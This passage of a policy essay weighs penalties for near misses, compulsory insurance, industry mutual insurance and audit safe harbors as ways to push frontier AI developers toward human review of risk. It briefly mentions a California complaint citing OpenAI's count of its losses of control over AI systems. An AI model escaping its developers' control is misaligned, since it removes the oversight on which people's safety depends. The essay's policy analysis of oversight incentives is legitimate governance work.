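Suppose the human review would also remove a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. A $5 billion penalty for each near miss would then add $50 million to the value of the review. Courts probably couldn't impose a $5 billion penalty on their own. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a near miss that did $10 million of damage would usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages. If nobody was harmed, there would usually be no private lawsuit. Congress would have to create a civil penalty instead.

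The worst side effect is that companies might stop looking for near misses. In its complaint, California already uses OpenAI's own count of its losses of control against the company. A developer that expected to pay $5 billion for each case it found would have a strong reason not to search its records. The penalty should therefore be much lower for companies that promptly report what they find, and highest for those that conceal it. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who quickly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty.

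### Compulsory insurance

A law could require the developer to insure against harm it can't pay for. If an insurer covered the next $500 billion and cut the premium by $50 million when the developer bought the human review, the developer would save $100 million in total. The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the review was good, so the insurer needs much the same access as an outside reviewer. If the insurer used the same AI model as the developer to read the evidence, it could underprice the same risk.

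No insurer could offer that much cover today. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held roughly $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. American nuclear operators deal with a smaller version of this problem by pooling their risk. They buy $500 million of cover for each plant, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

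*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Members would have a financial reason to object if one of them relied on an untested AI reviewer. But they might also tolerate a risky practice they all profited from, so someone outside the industry should help set the standards.

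### Safe harbors for audited companies

A safe harbor protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard, such as passing an audit. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical also faces $40 million of expected liability from other risks, and a safe harbor would remove that liability if the developer bought the human review. The developer would then gain $90 million in total from the review, so it would buy it. But victims of the other risks would lose their compensation, and the developer would have less reason to prevent those harms.

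If a $5 million audit gave the same protection from liability, the developer would buy the audit instead. California's legislature dropped a milder form of this protection from SB 813. The protection AI companies seek is also unpopular in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a liability shield "bad business for the American people", according to Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026).

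A narrower safe harbor could still be useful. It might protect a developer from punitive damages, but only for dangers the audit had examined, and the developer would still have to compensate victims. The developer would lose the protection if it had withheld evidence from the auditor, or if the auditor had relied on the developer's own model to judge the evidence.
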